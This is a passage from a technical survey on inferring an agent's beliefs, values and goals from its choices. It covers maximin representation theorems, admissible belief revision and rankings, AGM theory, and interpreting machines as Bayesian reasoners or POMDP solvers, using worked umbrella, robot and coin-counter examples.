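The result also shows that describing behaviour by values can take much less space than listing the policy. Let n be the number of worlds multiplied by the number of actions. Storing the values takes space of order n log n, while a table of the policy may need exponentially more. With 20 worlds and two actions, 40 small whole numbers can replace a table of 1,048,575 rows. Brafman and Tennenholtz add that even the values take too much space for many practical problems, because the number of worlds is enormous.

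The same compactness makes prediction possible. If an agent has two actions, its choices for single worlds and pairs of worlds determine all its other choices. An observer who had seen the first six rows of the sweater table could have worked out the seventh. With 20 worlds, 210 observations would determine more than a million further choices, provided the policy fits maximin.

### Failing maximin and failing every criterion

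A policy that breaks closure under unions may be sensible under another decision criterion. Brafman and Tennenholtz give the example of Alex, who likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes all other kinds. He will eat an unmarked bar if he knows that it is either Swiss or American, or that it is either Swiss or French. Closure then requires him to eat it if it may be any of the three. If he would eat a bar that is either Swiss or from any one other country, closure requires him to eat it however many countries it could come from, even if the chance that it is Swiss becomes very small.

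Someone who weighed the chances would stop eating the bar once the list of possible countries grew long enough. Suppose eating a Swiss bar is worth 3, eating any other is worth −2, leaving the bar is worth 0, and all the countries on the list are equally likely. With two countries, the average value of eating is 0.5, so she eats. With three it is −1/3, so she doesn't. An expected-utility model fits her behaviour exactly, but no maximin model does.

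Her choices violate closure under unions because the two sets overlap, so Swiss chocolate counts once in each. When the sets share no worlds, closure under unions amounts to a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which agents who maximise expected utility also satisfy. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider this restricted form essential to rational choice among simple actions, but not among plans during which the agent will learn more. They observe that the unrestricted form comes from ignoring how likely each world is.

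Even the restricted form fails for some well-known criteria. The Hurwicz criterion ranks actions by a weighted average of their worst and best values. Suppose it weights the two equally and the values are

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Action b | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

If only worlds 1 and 2 are possible, a scores 5 and b scores 4.5. If only worlds 3 and 4 are possible, a scores 6 and b scores 5.5. If all four are possible, a scores 5 and b scores 5.5, so the agent switches to b.

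The behaviour of the woman with the umbrella is harder to represent than this agent's. Taking the umbrella is better in both worlds she considers possible, so leaving it contradicts any criterion that favours an action that is better in every possible world. Maximin, expected utility and the Hurwicz criterion are all of this kind.

### A correction for minmax regret

Brafman and Tennenholtz also claimed that the same policies fit minmax regret and the competitive ratio. If that were true, an observer who ascribed the wrong one of these three criteria could always compensate by ascribing different values. *A representation theorem for minmax regret policies* (2007) corrected the claim. Closure under unions and acyclicity are necessary for minmax regret and the competitive ratio but not sufficient, and a complete characterisation needs a further condition called "best-equally strictness".

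Indifference between two acts can distinguish maximin from minmax regret. Suppose an umbrella is useless in a gale, so that taking it and leaving it are both worth 1, while in light rain taking it is worth 2 and leaving it is worth 1. Someone who knows only that one of the two is coming is indifferent under maximin, because the worst value is 1 either way. Under minmax regret he must strictly prefer to take the umbrella, because taking it never causes regret, while leaving it causes a regret of 1 in light rain. If he is indifferent, maximin can represent his behaviour, but minmax regret cannot do so with any values that make the umbrella useless in a gale and useful in light rain.

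The original claim still holds for agents that are never indifferent. Given values that fit maximin, the observer can raise the value of the best action in each world to a common maximum without changing any choice. An action's regret in each world is then its shortfall from that maximum, so the action with the highest worst-case value is always the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

### Ascribing beliefs when the values are known

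In the maximin theorem, the observer takes the possible worlds as given and looks for values. When ascribing beliefs, the observer instead knows what the agent wants and asks which of the possible worlds the agent treats as plausible.

Brafman and Tennenholtz first answered this question in 1994 for *goal-seeking* agents, whose utility is 1 if they reach their goal and 0 if they do not. Under maximin, a plan scores 1 only if it reaches the goal in every plausible world. No belief fits the robot that drives in circles, because circling scores 0 whatever the robot believes, while a tour of A, B and C would score 1 by finding the can wherever it was. In 1997 Brafman and Tennenholtz also gave conditions under which their two criteria for choosing between models leave only one model.

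Another paper of 1997 extended the theorem from utilities of 0 and 1 to any values, provided they are all different. Consider a man with these known values:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 3 | 2 |
| Leave umbrella | 1 | 4 |

He has no information about the weather and leaves his umbrella at home. If he were guarding against both rain and dry weather, he would have taken it, because taking it is worth at least 2 and leaving it could be worth only 1. The observer can explain his choice by ascribing to him the belief that it will stay dry, since in dry weather leaving the umbrella is worth 4 and taking it is worth 2. He thus treats dry weather as more plausible than rain.

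Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such an ascription is possible exactly when two conditions hold. The first is that the plausibility comparisons contain no cycle. If the man's other choices showed that he considered rain more plausible than snow, and snow more plausible than dry weather, no belief could fit his choices. The second condition applies to any local state in which the agent prefers one action to another. If the plausible world in which the rejected action does worst is paired with any other plausible world, the agent must have the same preference when it knows only that one of the two is real.

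With the values fixed in this way, beliefs explain behaviour that maximin over all possible worlds could not. But Brafman and Tennenholtz show that if the observer may choose the values too, any policy that fits maximin with a plausibility ranking of the worlds also fits maximin without one. Adding 4 to both of the man's values for rain, making them 7 and 5, turns one model of him into the other. His worst value is now 2 if he takes the umbrella and 4 if he leaves it, so he leaves it even though he is guarding against both kinds of weather. One observer can describe him as believing that it will stay dry, and another as having no opinion but not minding rain. His choices are the same on both descriptions, so an observer would need independent knowledge of his values to decide between them.

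### A goal for every system

The conclusion of McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, seems to contradict all of this. They consider systems that receive an input and produce an output, possibly at random, at each step, and they assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer interprets the system by ascribing to it a goal, which is an event that counts as success, and a belief about which environment it is in, which need not resemble the real one. The interpretation is permissible if the system's policy maximises the probability that success occurs at least once in the ascribed environment.

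On these terms every system has an interpretation. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), gives the proofs and defines a "doom" environment where success never occurs. Every policy has zero chance of success there, so every policy is optimal. Similarly, any choices a shopper makes are optimal under a constant utility function.

One could try to exclude such empty interpretations by requiring that the system's policy be the *only* optimal one for some goal and environment. McGregor and colleagues proved that the policies that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, which involve no randomness.

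Half of the proof shows that a policy that acts at random is never the only best one. Such a policy is a mixture of other policies, so its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs, and at least one of them must do as well as the average.

For the other half, they take any deterministic policy and build an environment in which it is uniquely optimal. At every step the environment produces success with a probability of 3/4, as long as the system has so far done exactly what the policy prescribes. After a single departure it becomes the doom environment for good. A system that follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. A system that is bound to depart from it at the first step has one chance of success and fails with a probability of 1/4. If it departs at the third step, it has three chances and fails with a probability of 1/64, and at the tenth step the probability of failure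 is about one in a million. The policy is uniquely optimal because this loss, however small, is never zero.

The woman with the umbrella now has a goal that fits her behaviour. She believes that she must take the umbrella when the forecast is for rain or dry weather, and leave it when there is no forecast. She also believes that if she ever does otherwise, she will have no further chance of success.

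The theorem has an exception for systems with limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to turn off at the second exit of a motorway but cannot remember whether he has passed any exits. If he always turns, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never turns, he doesn't leave at all. If he turns with probability p at each exit, his chance of success is (1 − p) × p, which is highest at p = 1/2. The single best policy for a driver with no memory is therefore to toss a coin at each exit.

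McGregor and colleagues call their theorem a no-go result. Among systems without such limits, it leaves only one feature by which a test could detect agent-like behaviour, which is that the system doesn't act at random. Plenty of devices that nobody would call agents don't act at random either.

### What an observer has to hold fixed

If every system can be given beliefs and a goal, assuming that an agent's behaviour is representable appears to rule nothing out. This triviality objection is correct for interpretations of the kind just described. To write down the environment that fits the woman with the umbrella, the observer must already know what she does in every situation, so the ascribed goal repeats that information and predicts nothing more. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an ascription would ever usefully explain a real agent. They call the lack of any way to rank interpretations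 a crucial gap in their framework, and they suspect that it can be filled by considering the limits on what real agents can compute.

The objection does not apply to the theorems that exclude some behaviour, because the observer has less of this freedom in those theorems. In the umbrella example, closure under unions excludes the woman's policy only because having no forecast leaves open the same two worlds, rain and dry, that the forecasts distinguish. In the framework of McGregor and colleagues, a missing forecast is a third input, and the observer can ascribe an environment in which that input has any consequences.

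An observer could likewise make her policy fit maximin by supposing that mornings without a forecast are different worlds, in which she is late and has no time to look for the umbrella. This supposition is ad hoc unless she really is late on those mornings, and the observer would need evidence of that other than whether she takes the umbrella.

The values have to stay the same too. If the shopper's tastes may change from one week to the next, her two purchases no longer conflict, and neither would any others. The values also need some restriction, such as the assumption that there is always something she would like a little better, because otherwise a constant utility function fits any behaviour. The observer also has to name a decision criterion. For example, the behaviour of the woman who stops eating unmarked chocolate when the list of countries grows can't be represented under maximin,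 but it is consistent with expected utility.

So an observer can test the assumption if they fix three things before looking at the choices: the decision criterion, the worlds that each local state leaves open, and a set of admissible values that do not change from one situation to the next. To ascribe beliefs in particular, the observer also needs to know the values themselves, or have a reason like Savage's for treating them as independent of the state. Otherwise a belief that it will stay dry and an indifference to rain could explain the same choices. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour, usually takes the environment as known instead and leaves only the goal open.

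The situations must also overlap enough for a conflict to arise. If prices had stayed the same and only the shopper's budget had grown from £6 to £9, she could have afforded the first week's bundle in the second week, but not the second week's bundle in the first. Her purchases could not then have broken GARP, whatever she chose, so we would have learned nothing about her from the test.

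## When belief change can be treated as following a rule

Even if beliefs and preferences account for everything an agent has done so far, an observer can predict its next action only if its beliefs also change methodically.

Suppose the can might also be at a fourth place, D, 3 metres behind the robot's starting point and so out of its sight. If the robot sets off towards the point halfway between A and B, an observer can still ascribe the belief {A, B}, because a robot that considered D plausible would have backed up a metre to check it first. On this route B comes into view slightly before A. Suppose the robot sees that B is empty. If its new belief need not depend on its old one, the new belief could be any of the seven non-empty subsets of {A, C, D}. These favour different actions, and knowing the old belief doesn't help the observer choose between them. But if the robot only removes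 B from its old belief, A remains, and the observer can predict that the robot will drive on to A.

### How agents should revise and how they do

Nittka (2008), in *A Method for Reasoning about other Agents' Beliefs from Observations*, separates the question of how an agent should revise its beliefs from that of what another agent actually believes as information comes in. An agent that breaks a sound rule of reasoning has made a mistake, but if it breaks the rule an observer was using to predict it, the observer needs a different rule.

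Brafman and Tennenholtz looked for conditions on an agent's behaviour under which an observer can ascribe to it beliefs that change according to a given rule.

An observer can be right about an agent's beliefs and wrong about how it revises them. The 2020 paper *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* models an explainer who has separate beliefs about what other agents believe and how they revise those beliefs. In the model, the success of an explanation depends on the accuracy of both.

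### Admissible belief change

The rule that Brafman and Tennenholtz studied is to keep exactly those plausible worlds that fit the new information, as long as any do. Let B(l) be the set of worlds the agent considers plausible in local state l, and let PW(l′) be the set of worlds compatible with its next local state, l′. Each world in B(l) changes when the agent acts, so the observer first carries it forward by one action. Then

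B(l′) = (the worlds in B(l), carried forward) ∩ PW(l′),

provided that this set is not empty. If it is empty, l′ is a *revision state*, and B(l′) may be any non-empty part of PW(l′). A belief assignment is *admissible* if it obeys this rule at every step.

The agent may not drop a world that is consistent with the new information or add one that it had considered implausible. A robot that believes {A, B} and sees that B is empty must therefore believe {A}, not {C} or {A, C}.

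If the robot reaches the halfway point and finds that A is empty too, it is in a revision state. It would have to believe {C} if A, B and C were the only possible places, and an observer could then predict its next move despite the surprise. But D is also possible, so {C}, {D} and {C, D} are all admissible beliefs.

### One ranking for the whole run

Admissible beliefs have a simple structure if the agent has *perfect recall*, meaning that its local state always contains all its earlier local states. Brafman and Tennenholtz's ranking theorem states that such an agent's beliefs are admissible if and only if they come from a single ranking of the initial worlds, with ties allowed. In every local state, the worlds the agent considers plausible are the best-ranked of those still possible.

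Three rankings fit a robot that starts out believing {A, B}:

| Ranking, most plausible first | Belief at the start | Belief when A and B are empty | Next move | Belief if that place is empty too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, then C, then D | {A, B} | {C} | towards C | {D} |
| A and B, then D, then C | {A, B} | {D} | back towards D | {C} |
| A and B, then C and D together | {A, B} | {C, D} | towards C | {D} |

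In the last row the robot tries C first because C is 6 metres away and D almost 13.

One can rank each world by the number of surprises the agent would go through, if that world were real, before considering it plausible. In the first row, A and B have rank 0, C has rank 1 and D has rank 2. Once the agent considers the real world plausible, no true information can exclude it. So in any local state, all the plausible worlds have the same rank, and the other worlds that are still possible have higher ranks.

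The theorem fails for forgetful agents. Suppose a radio message tells the robot whether the can is at A, and the robot forgets the message before acting on it. Before forgetting, it believed {A} if the message was yes and, say, {B} if the message was no. After forgetting, it is in the same local state either way and so has the same belief, but the rule would require {A} in one case and {B} in the other.

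The theorem lets an observer use one fixed ranking for the whole run instead of making a new guess at every surprise. But the observer learns the ranking only a piece at a time. Up to the halfway point, the robot behaves identically under all three rankings. If it then turns back towards D, only one ranking still fits, and the observer can predict that it will try C next.

An observer may also know the ranking in advance. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* describes an agent that tests an electronic circuit and always believes in the smallest number of faults that would explain the results. Suppose the results so far fit a fault in component 1, a fault in component 3, or faults in both 2 and 7. The agent believes that either 1 or 3 is faulty. If another test shows that both work, the agent turns to pairs of faults. Anyone who knows this rule can predict what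 the agent will believe, even after a result contradicts its current beliefs.

### Plans that stay best

Brafman and Tennenholtz then asked what else follows from admissible beliefs. Their results apply to agents with perfect recall, finitely many local states and finite runs. They also require the decision criterion to satisfy the sure-thing principle, which amounts to closure under unions for sets that share no worlds. They omitted the proofs for lack of space.

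If an agent with admissible beliefs adopts the best policy at the start, that policy will still be best in all later states, so the agent only needs to plan once. An observer can then use a single ascribed belief to explain a long stretch of its behaviour.

A plan that is best by a robot's initial beliefs may stop being best after the first surprise. A robot that is certain the can is at A might plan to drive there and, if the can is missing, to drive in circles. By its initial beliefs this plan is as good as any, because it doesn't expect to need the second part. Once it finds A empty, driving in circles is no longer best.

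Ties between plans cause trouble even when nothing surprises the agent. Maximin satisfies the sure-thing principle as Brafman and Tennenholtz define it. But a maximin robot that considers B and D plausible judges its plans by the long trip to B, so planning to circle D once before stopping there ranks as high as planning to drive straight to it. Once the robot sees the can at D, driving straight to it is better. An agent that ranks plans by their average outcome would not rank these two plans equally, since every wasted metre lowers the average.

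A related result concerns *backwards induction*, in which an agent first chooses the best action for each of the last decisions it might face. It then works back to the present, taking its later choices as given. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that if the agent's beliefs are admissible, the resulting policy is also the best overall when judged from the start. The maximin robot could therefore plan backwards without doing worse, and it would drive straight to D.

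They conclude that an observer can model agents who act in accordance with backwards induction as having admissible beliefs even if their beliefs are not admissible. This is too broad if the observer already knows what the agent values. Consider a woman who believes at eight o'clock that it will stay dry and at nine, having learnt nothing in between, that it will rain. Her options have these values:

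| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus at eight | 5 | 8 |
| Walk, then take the open path at nine | 10 | 3 |
| Walk, then take the covered path at nine | 6 | 4 |

At nine she will choose the covered path, because she will then expect rain, which makes the covered path worth 4 and the open path 3. At eight she foresees this and values walking at 6 and the bus at 5, so she sets out on foot. Since she learns nothing on the way, an admissible belief would have to stay the same, and no such belief explains what she does. If she had expected dry weather throughout, she would have taken the open path. If she had expected rain, she would have taken the bus. If she had considered both plausible, she would also have taken the bus under maximin.

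An observer could still make the agent fit by choosing her utilities as well as her beliefs. A corollary of the theorem allows a new utility function, but an observer who relies on it gives up some of what was known about the agent's goals.

### Finding admissible beliefs

The main result for ascription applies when an observer knows the agent's whole policy. If the observer can find a belief that explains the policy at the start, and one for each revision state, then some admissible belief assignment explains the policy in every local state. Brafman and Tennenholtz infer that admissibility is "almost free".

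The idea behind this, leaving aside ties, is that if a belief makes the whole plan best at the start, it still explains the plan as the agent discards the worlds it has ruled out. If a surprise rules out every world the agent considered possible, the belief ascribed at the revision state explains the plan from then on.

Under the same conditions, the observer can also avoid comparing whole policies, because there is a utility function on states such that the agent always takes the action whose immediate result looks best. The utility of a state then has to account for the rest of the trip, much as a chess player's evaluation of a position accounts for the rest of the game.

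Brafman and Tennenholtz also give an algorithm for finding the beliefs. In outline, the observer should

1. start with all the worlds that are possible in the agent's first local state;
2. narrow them to the largest set that explains the policy there, and stop if there isn't one, because then no admissible belief fits;
3. follow the policy forward, discarding the worlds that each new piece of information excludes;
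4. if the remaining worlds fail to explain some later action, find the largest part of them that does explain it, remove the others from the initial belief and go back to step 2;
5. once everything fits, keep these beliefs and repeat the procedure from each revision state.

The algorithm produces the belief assignment with the fewest assumptions. For example, if the robot turns towards C after finding A and B empty, and would go on to D if C were empty too, the algorithm ascribes {C, D} rather than {C}.

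The running time is at most on the order of i² × m × c, where i is the number of possible initial worlds, m is the number of local states the agent could encounter, and c is the time it takes to find the largest suitable set in one local state. With four initial worlds and ten local states, that is about 160 such searches. But if the agent is uncertain about thirty yes-or-no questions, there are about a billion initial worlds, and i² is about a billion billion.

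### What "almost free" leaves out

Most of the restriction comes from the theorem's premise. A single belief explains the policy at the start only if it makes the entire plan best up to the first surprise. The woman who changes her mind about the weather fails this condition, and so does a robot that heads for the gap between A and B, sees that B is empty and leaves for C without looking at A. The premise therefore already excludes many agents whose beliefs change unmethodically. This means the two assumptions behind prediction are not independent, because assuming that beliefs can explain an agent's whole plan already implies much of the assumption that those beliefs change methodically.

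An observer who has watched a single run also does not know the whole policy, because they have not seen what the robot will do next. The theorem guarantees that admissible beliefs exist for a suitable policy, but the observer is trying to predict the part of the policy that is missing. Admissibility is therefore an assumption about future behaviour, and it may be false.

Even if the assumption is true, it may predict very little. A robot might search twenty places for an object, always certain which place holds it and always wrong until the last. Each time it finds a place empty, it reaches a revision state and may become certain of any place it has not yet searched. Its beliefs would be admissible in any of the about 2.4 billion billion possible search orders. Without some knowledge of the ranking, the observer can predict only that the robot won't return to a place it knows to be empty.

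How an agent would respond to a surprise can affect behaviour even if no surprise occurs. Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, points out that whether a player's choice is rational depends partly on how the players would revise their beliefs after surprising information. For instance, a player may avoid an unexpected move because of what the opponent would conclude from it.

Perfect recall is also a demanding condition, since people forget and machines overwrite their memory. Alechina and Logan (2010), in *Belief ascription under bounded resources*, studied agents that ascribe beliefs and inference rules to one another. They showed that when the agents have limited memory and computing power, nothing can guarantee correct ascriptions, even in the limit. Their proposed solution involves ascribing reasoning strategies as well.

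### The AGM postulates and repeated revision

The best-known account of how an agent should revise its beliefs is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents what an agent believes as a set of sentences and sets out eight postulates. In plain terms, they require that

- the agent comes to believe the news, and its beliefs remain consistent unless the news contradicts itself;
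- news that is logically equivalent has the same effect, however it is worded;
- if the news is consistent with the agent's beliefs, the agent adds it, draws the consequences and gives nothing up;
- if the agent would still consider a second piece of news possible after accepting the first, learning both together has the same effect as accepting the first and then adding the second.

Agents that satisfy these postulates behave as though they ranked all possible worlds and, on hearing some news, adopted the most plausible worlds in which it is true. So AGM and admissibility both involve a ranking, and they agree when the news is unsurprising. But with admissible beliefs one ranking covers every surprise in the run, whereas in AGM the agent has a ranking for each set of beliefs, and the postulates do not constrain how the ranking after one revision relates to the ranking before it.

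AGM also makes the result of a revision depend only on the agent's current beliefs and the new information. Friedman and Halpern consider this unreasonable. Suppose a host believes that Anna and Ben are both coming to dinner, and is surer of Ben. If he learns that at most one of them can come, he will expect Ben. But suppose Anna had phoned beforehand to confirm. The host already expected her, so the call would not have changed what he believed. Yet on learning that at most one of them could come, he would expect Anna. An AGM rule has to give the same answer in both cases.

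A fixed ranking gives the right answer in each case. Anna's call rules out the worlds in which she stays at home. None of these was plausible, so the host's beliefs stay the same, but when he learns that one guest will be missing, he can no longer conclude that it is Anna. An observer who knows only an agent's current beliefs may therefore be unable to predict how it will respond to a surprise, because the response can depend on something the agent learnt earlier, even if that changed none of its beliefs at the time.

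Research on successive changes of belief, or *iterated revision*, has largely moved to richer descriptions of the agent. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, among others, proposed rules that turn a ranking and a piece of news into a new ranking, from which the next revision can start.

Friedman and Halpern treat revision as conditioning, as in Bayesian updating but without requiring numbers. The agent begins with a view of how plausible each possible course of events is. As it learns more, it discards those that its information excludes and leaves the relative plausibility of the others unchanged. They proved that this can reproduce any AGM revision of a consistent set of beliefs. For repeated revisions, they had to let the result depend on the agent's whole state and add a postulate that learning two compatible facts one after the other has the same effect as learning them together. The robot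 with a fixed ranking also satisfies this postulate, since it ends up with the same belief whether it sees that A and B are empty at the same time or one after the other.

### What counts as an observation

All these rules need an account of what the agent has learnt. In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern argue that a theory of belief change must specify whether the agent knows its observations to be true or merely believes them. This becomes important when an agent learns one thing and later its opposite, because no possible world fits both observations if both must be true.

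Brafman and Tennenholtz's model can handle contradictory reports if the observer describes the local state carefully. Suppose a colleague radios the robot that A is empty and later that the can is at A. The robot knows that it received both reports, but not whether either is true. The first report is mistaken in some possible worlds and the second in others, and the robot can rank these worlds like any others. The observer must then consider many more worlds and needs some idea of how much the robot trusts its colleague.

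Describing observations in this way also captures what an agent learns from being able to make them. In Friedman and Halpern's example, a trekker in Nepal observes that it is raining in Boston, and may infer that Nepal has cable television. AGM does not allow for this inference, because in AGM an observation conveys only that the observed sentence is true.

Belief change is more complicated when the agent also acts. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) describes an agent that dips what it believes is litmus paper into a beaker to find out what the beaker contains. Suppose the paper doesn't react as litmus would. If the agent revises only its beliefs about the situation after dipping, it may end up with a belief that dipping could not have led to. It should first revise its belief about what the paper was at the start, and then work out the effect of dipping it.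 The agent then believes that the paper is not litmus and has no definite view about the beaker. The ranking theorem follows the same order, because the agent ranks initial worlds and then carries them forward through its actions.

### Reconstructing beliefs from a record of news

Brafman and Tennenholtz infer beliefs from actions. Booth and Nittka's *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations* (2005) instead starts from a record of what an agent heard and something it believed after each piece of news. A program might keep such a record of a dialogue with a user, and a court might need one to establish who knew what at the time of a crime.

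The agent is assumed to keep an ordered list of everything it has heard, and a *core belief* that it never gives up. To work out what it believes, the agent starts from the core and goes back through the list from the most recent item, adding each item that is consistent with what it has already collected and skipping the rest. The observer doesn't know the core, or what was on the list when the record began, and looks for a core and a starting list that would reproduce the record.

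Nittka and Booth (2007) note that many combinations of a core and initial beliefs usually fit the same record. They choose the weakest core that works, then ascribe as few beliefs as possible, as early in the record as possible. Suppose an agent hears that it is raining and then believes that the match is off. Their method ascribes to it only the initial belief that if it rains, the match is off. If the agent next hears that it isn't raining, the method predicts that it will have no opinion about the match. If it hears instead that rain and a cancelled match don't go together today, the method predicts that it will still believe it is raining but stop believing the match is off, because it heard about the rain directly.

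If an agent hears that it is raining and believes the opposite, it must have a core belief that it is dry. But if it then hears that it is dry and concludes that it is raining, the method can't explain both responses with a consistent core, even though an agent that always believed the opposite of what it heard would be easy to predict. Booth and Nittka don't regard this as a failure, since such behaviour would be rational only in very special circumstances.

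Admissibility is loose enough to include the contrarian. The observer can suppose that the contrarian expected every weather report to be false, and so took the first one to be a lie. The second report contradicts the first, so they can't both be lies. The contrarian has then reached a revision state, where it may believe anything its information allows. Booth and Nittka's rule excludes more behaviour, so the observer can predict more about an agent that fits it.

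In *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs* (2008), Booth and Nittka extended the method to records of what an agent did not believe. For example, if a user asks whether something is true, the program can infer that the user believes neither that it is true nor that it is false. Finding the best explanation can be slow because their algorithm may have to go through exponentially many core beliefs.

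The method also depends on a complete record of what the agent heard, which Booth and Nittka call a rather strong assumption. Suppose an agent hears that a shop is open and believes it, then hears that today is Sunday and believes that the shop is closed. If it heard nothing else, its core belief must include that the shop is closed if it's Sunday. But if someone told it in between that the shop was closed, that message explains the change, and the observer has no reason to ascribe any belief about Sundays to the agent.

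## Reading beliefs from a system's internal states

Brafman and Tennenholtz's observer infers an agent's beliefs from its actions, whatever goes on inside it. Since 2021 several researchers have asked the stricter question of whether an observer who can inspect a system's workings can assign a belief to each internal state so that every physical step from one state to the next matches a Bayesian update. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, worked out the conditions for this.

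### The interpretation map

They start with a *machine*, which has a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a rule that gives the next state (or the chance of each possible next state) from the current state and the input. The observer then adds an *interpretation map* and a model of the inputs, neither of which has to exist inside the machine. The interpretation map assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over some hidden feature of the world, such as the bias of a coin. The model gives the probability of each input for each value of the hidden feature.

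An interpretation is *consistent* if the belief assigned to each new state is the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the belief assigned to the old state and taking the input as evidence. Suppose that everything is finite and the hidden feature never changes. If input s can take the machine from state y to state y′, then for every hypothesis h

ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = ψ(s | y) × ψ(h | y′).

Here ψ(h | y) is the probability that the interpretation map assigns to h in state y, and φ(s | h) is the probability of the input s if h is true. The overall probability of the input, ψ(s | y), is the sum of ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) over all hypotheses. Dividing both sides by ψ(s | y) gives Bayes' rule in its usual form. Virgo and colleagues also give a version for hidden features that change over time.

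If the ascribed belief gives an input no chance of occurring, both sides are zero and the next belief can be anything. One of their examples is a machine with three states, interpreted as undecided between two hypotheses, certain of the first, and certain of the second. Each input reveals which hypothesis is true. If the machine is certain of the first hypothesis and receives the input that reveals the second, it may move to any state, even at random, and the interpretation is still consistent. This is the counterpart of a revision state in admissible belief change.

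### Two machines that count coin tosses

The first machine has two counters, both of which start at 1. Heads adds 1 to the first counter and tails adds 1 to the second. An observer can read the machine as estimating the coin's bias x, meaning its chance of landing heads. When the counters stand at i and j, the observer ascribes the belief Beta(i, j), a distribution in which the probability density of each x is proportional to

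xⁱ⁻¹ × (1 − x)ʲ⁻¹.

At the start every bias is equally likely. After three heads and one tail the counters are at 4 and 2, and the ascribed belief is Beta(4, 2), whose mean is 4/6 = 2/3. If the coin lands heads again, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by x and rescales it, which gives Beta(5, 2). This matches the belief ascribed to the new state, since the counters are now at 5 and 2. Statisticians call a family of distributions a *conjugate prior* if updating any member by Bayes' rule gives another member, and any conjugate prior provides a machine with a consistent interpretation.

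The second machine stores only k, the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can read it as choosing between two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 3/4 of the time or that it does so 1/4 of the time. The ascribed probability of the first is

3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ).

The formula printed in the paper contains a slip, but this one satisfies the condition. After three heads and one tail, k is 2 and the probability is 9/10. If the last toss was heads, k was 1 before it and the probability was 3/4. The overall chance of heads on that toss was 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. The consistency condition requires 3/4 × 3/4 to equal 5/8 × 9/10, and both are 9/16.

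The first machine's counters also give the difference between them, so the second machine's interpretation can be applied to the first. An observer who finds the counters at 4 and 2 can therefore ascribe to the machine either a spread of possible biases around 2/3 or 90 per cent confidence that the bias is 3/4. The machine expects heads next with probability 2/3 on the first reading and 0.7 on the second. The gap can be much larger. After 510 heads and 500 tails, the machine puts the bias close to 1/2 on the first reading, but on the second it is almost certain that the bias is 3/4.

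Both readings are consistent, and nothing in the machine's workings favours either. Virgo and colleagues suggest that facts outside the machine, such as what its designer intended, might favour one.

### Machines with only trivial interpretations

Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which the observer ascribes the same belief to it in every state. Many finite machines have no other interpretation. In any state, the ascribed belief must give some input a positive probability. The condition then fixes the belief that follows that input, so every state the machine might move to on that input must have that belief. If the machine might move to any state, whatever its current state and input, then all its states must have the same belief.

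The argument depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. Suppose a finite machine updates perfectly except for a one-in-a-billion chance at each step that its memory jumps to a random state. Such a machine has only trivial interpretations, even though an observer who treated it as a Bayesian reasoner would almost never be wrong.

Limited storage causes a similar problem. If the second coin machine could count only to 100, seeing another head after reaching 100 would leave its state unchanged, whereas under Bayes' rule its confidence should rise slightly. Virgo and colleagues expect approximate reasoning to have its own consistency conditions, but the condition they give covers only exact updating. A real device could therefore fail the test and still be easy to predict from ascribed beliefs.

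### Consistent beliefs can be false

The condition concerns only the machine, not its surroundings. Suppose someone feeds the second coin machine alternating heads and tails. The ascribed probability that the coin favours heads then switches between 1/2 and 3/4 forever. The model wrongly treats the tosses as independent, and no state of the machine could record the pattern. But each step still matches Bayes' rule under that model, so the interpretation is consistent.

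Virgo and colleagues deliberately allow a system's model to differ from its actual environment, because a system that reasons correctly in one environment may end up in another where the same inferences fail. Early work on the free energy principle, a theory that treats organisms as modelling their surroundings, rules out this difference by deriving the model from the actual environment.

### Adding goals and actions

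A machine that only updates beliefs has no goal and takes no actions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the idea to systems that act. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard description of a task in which an agent cannot see everything that matters. It specifies the hidden states, the available actions, how each action changes the hidden state, what the agent then observes, and what reward it gets. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

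An observer can interpret a system as solving a POMDP if the beliefs assigned to its internal states follow Bayes' rule, taking its actions into account, and its output in each state is the best action for the assigned belief. The system never needs to receive the rewards, which may exist only in the interpretation. To prove that such systems exist, Biehl and Virgo built one from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. This system stores a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability of one of two hidden states, and changes its action when the number crosses 0.1188.

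Dennett recommends the intentional stance where it helps predict a system's behaviour. Biehl and Virgo instead ask whether the system's physical workings are consistent with the ascribed beliefs and goals, and they admit this assumes a lot of knowledge about the system.

Even with this knowledge, an observer may be unable to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose the second coin machine also guesses the next toss, and guesses tails when heads are ahead and heads when tails are ahead. One observer could keep the beliefs described above and ascribe the goal of guessing wrong. Another could ascribe the goal of guessing right, together with the belief that the coin makes up for past imbalances, so that tails has a probability of 3/4 whenever heads are ahead. Here the hidden state is the running difference, which the machine tracks perfectly. Both interpretations satisfy both conditions. The same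 difficulty arose in the example of the man who left his umbrella at home.

### Updating on not having succeeded

McGregor and colleagues developed a framework that fits a goal and an environment to any system's outward behaviour. They proved that such an ascription can stay consistent over time if the system has unlimited memory and computing power. After each action and observation, the observer can update the ascribed environment by Bayes' rule, and the result is again permissible, meaning that the system's policy still gives it the best chance of succeeding at least once.

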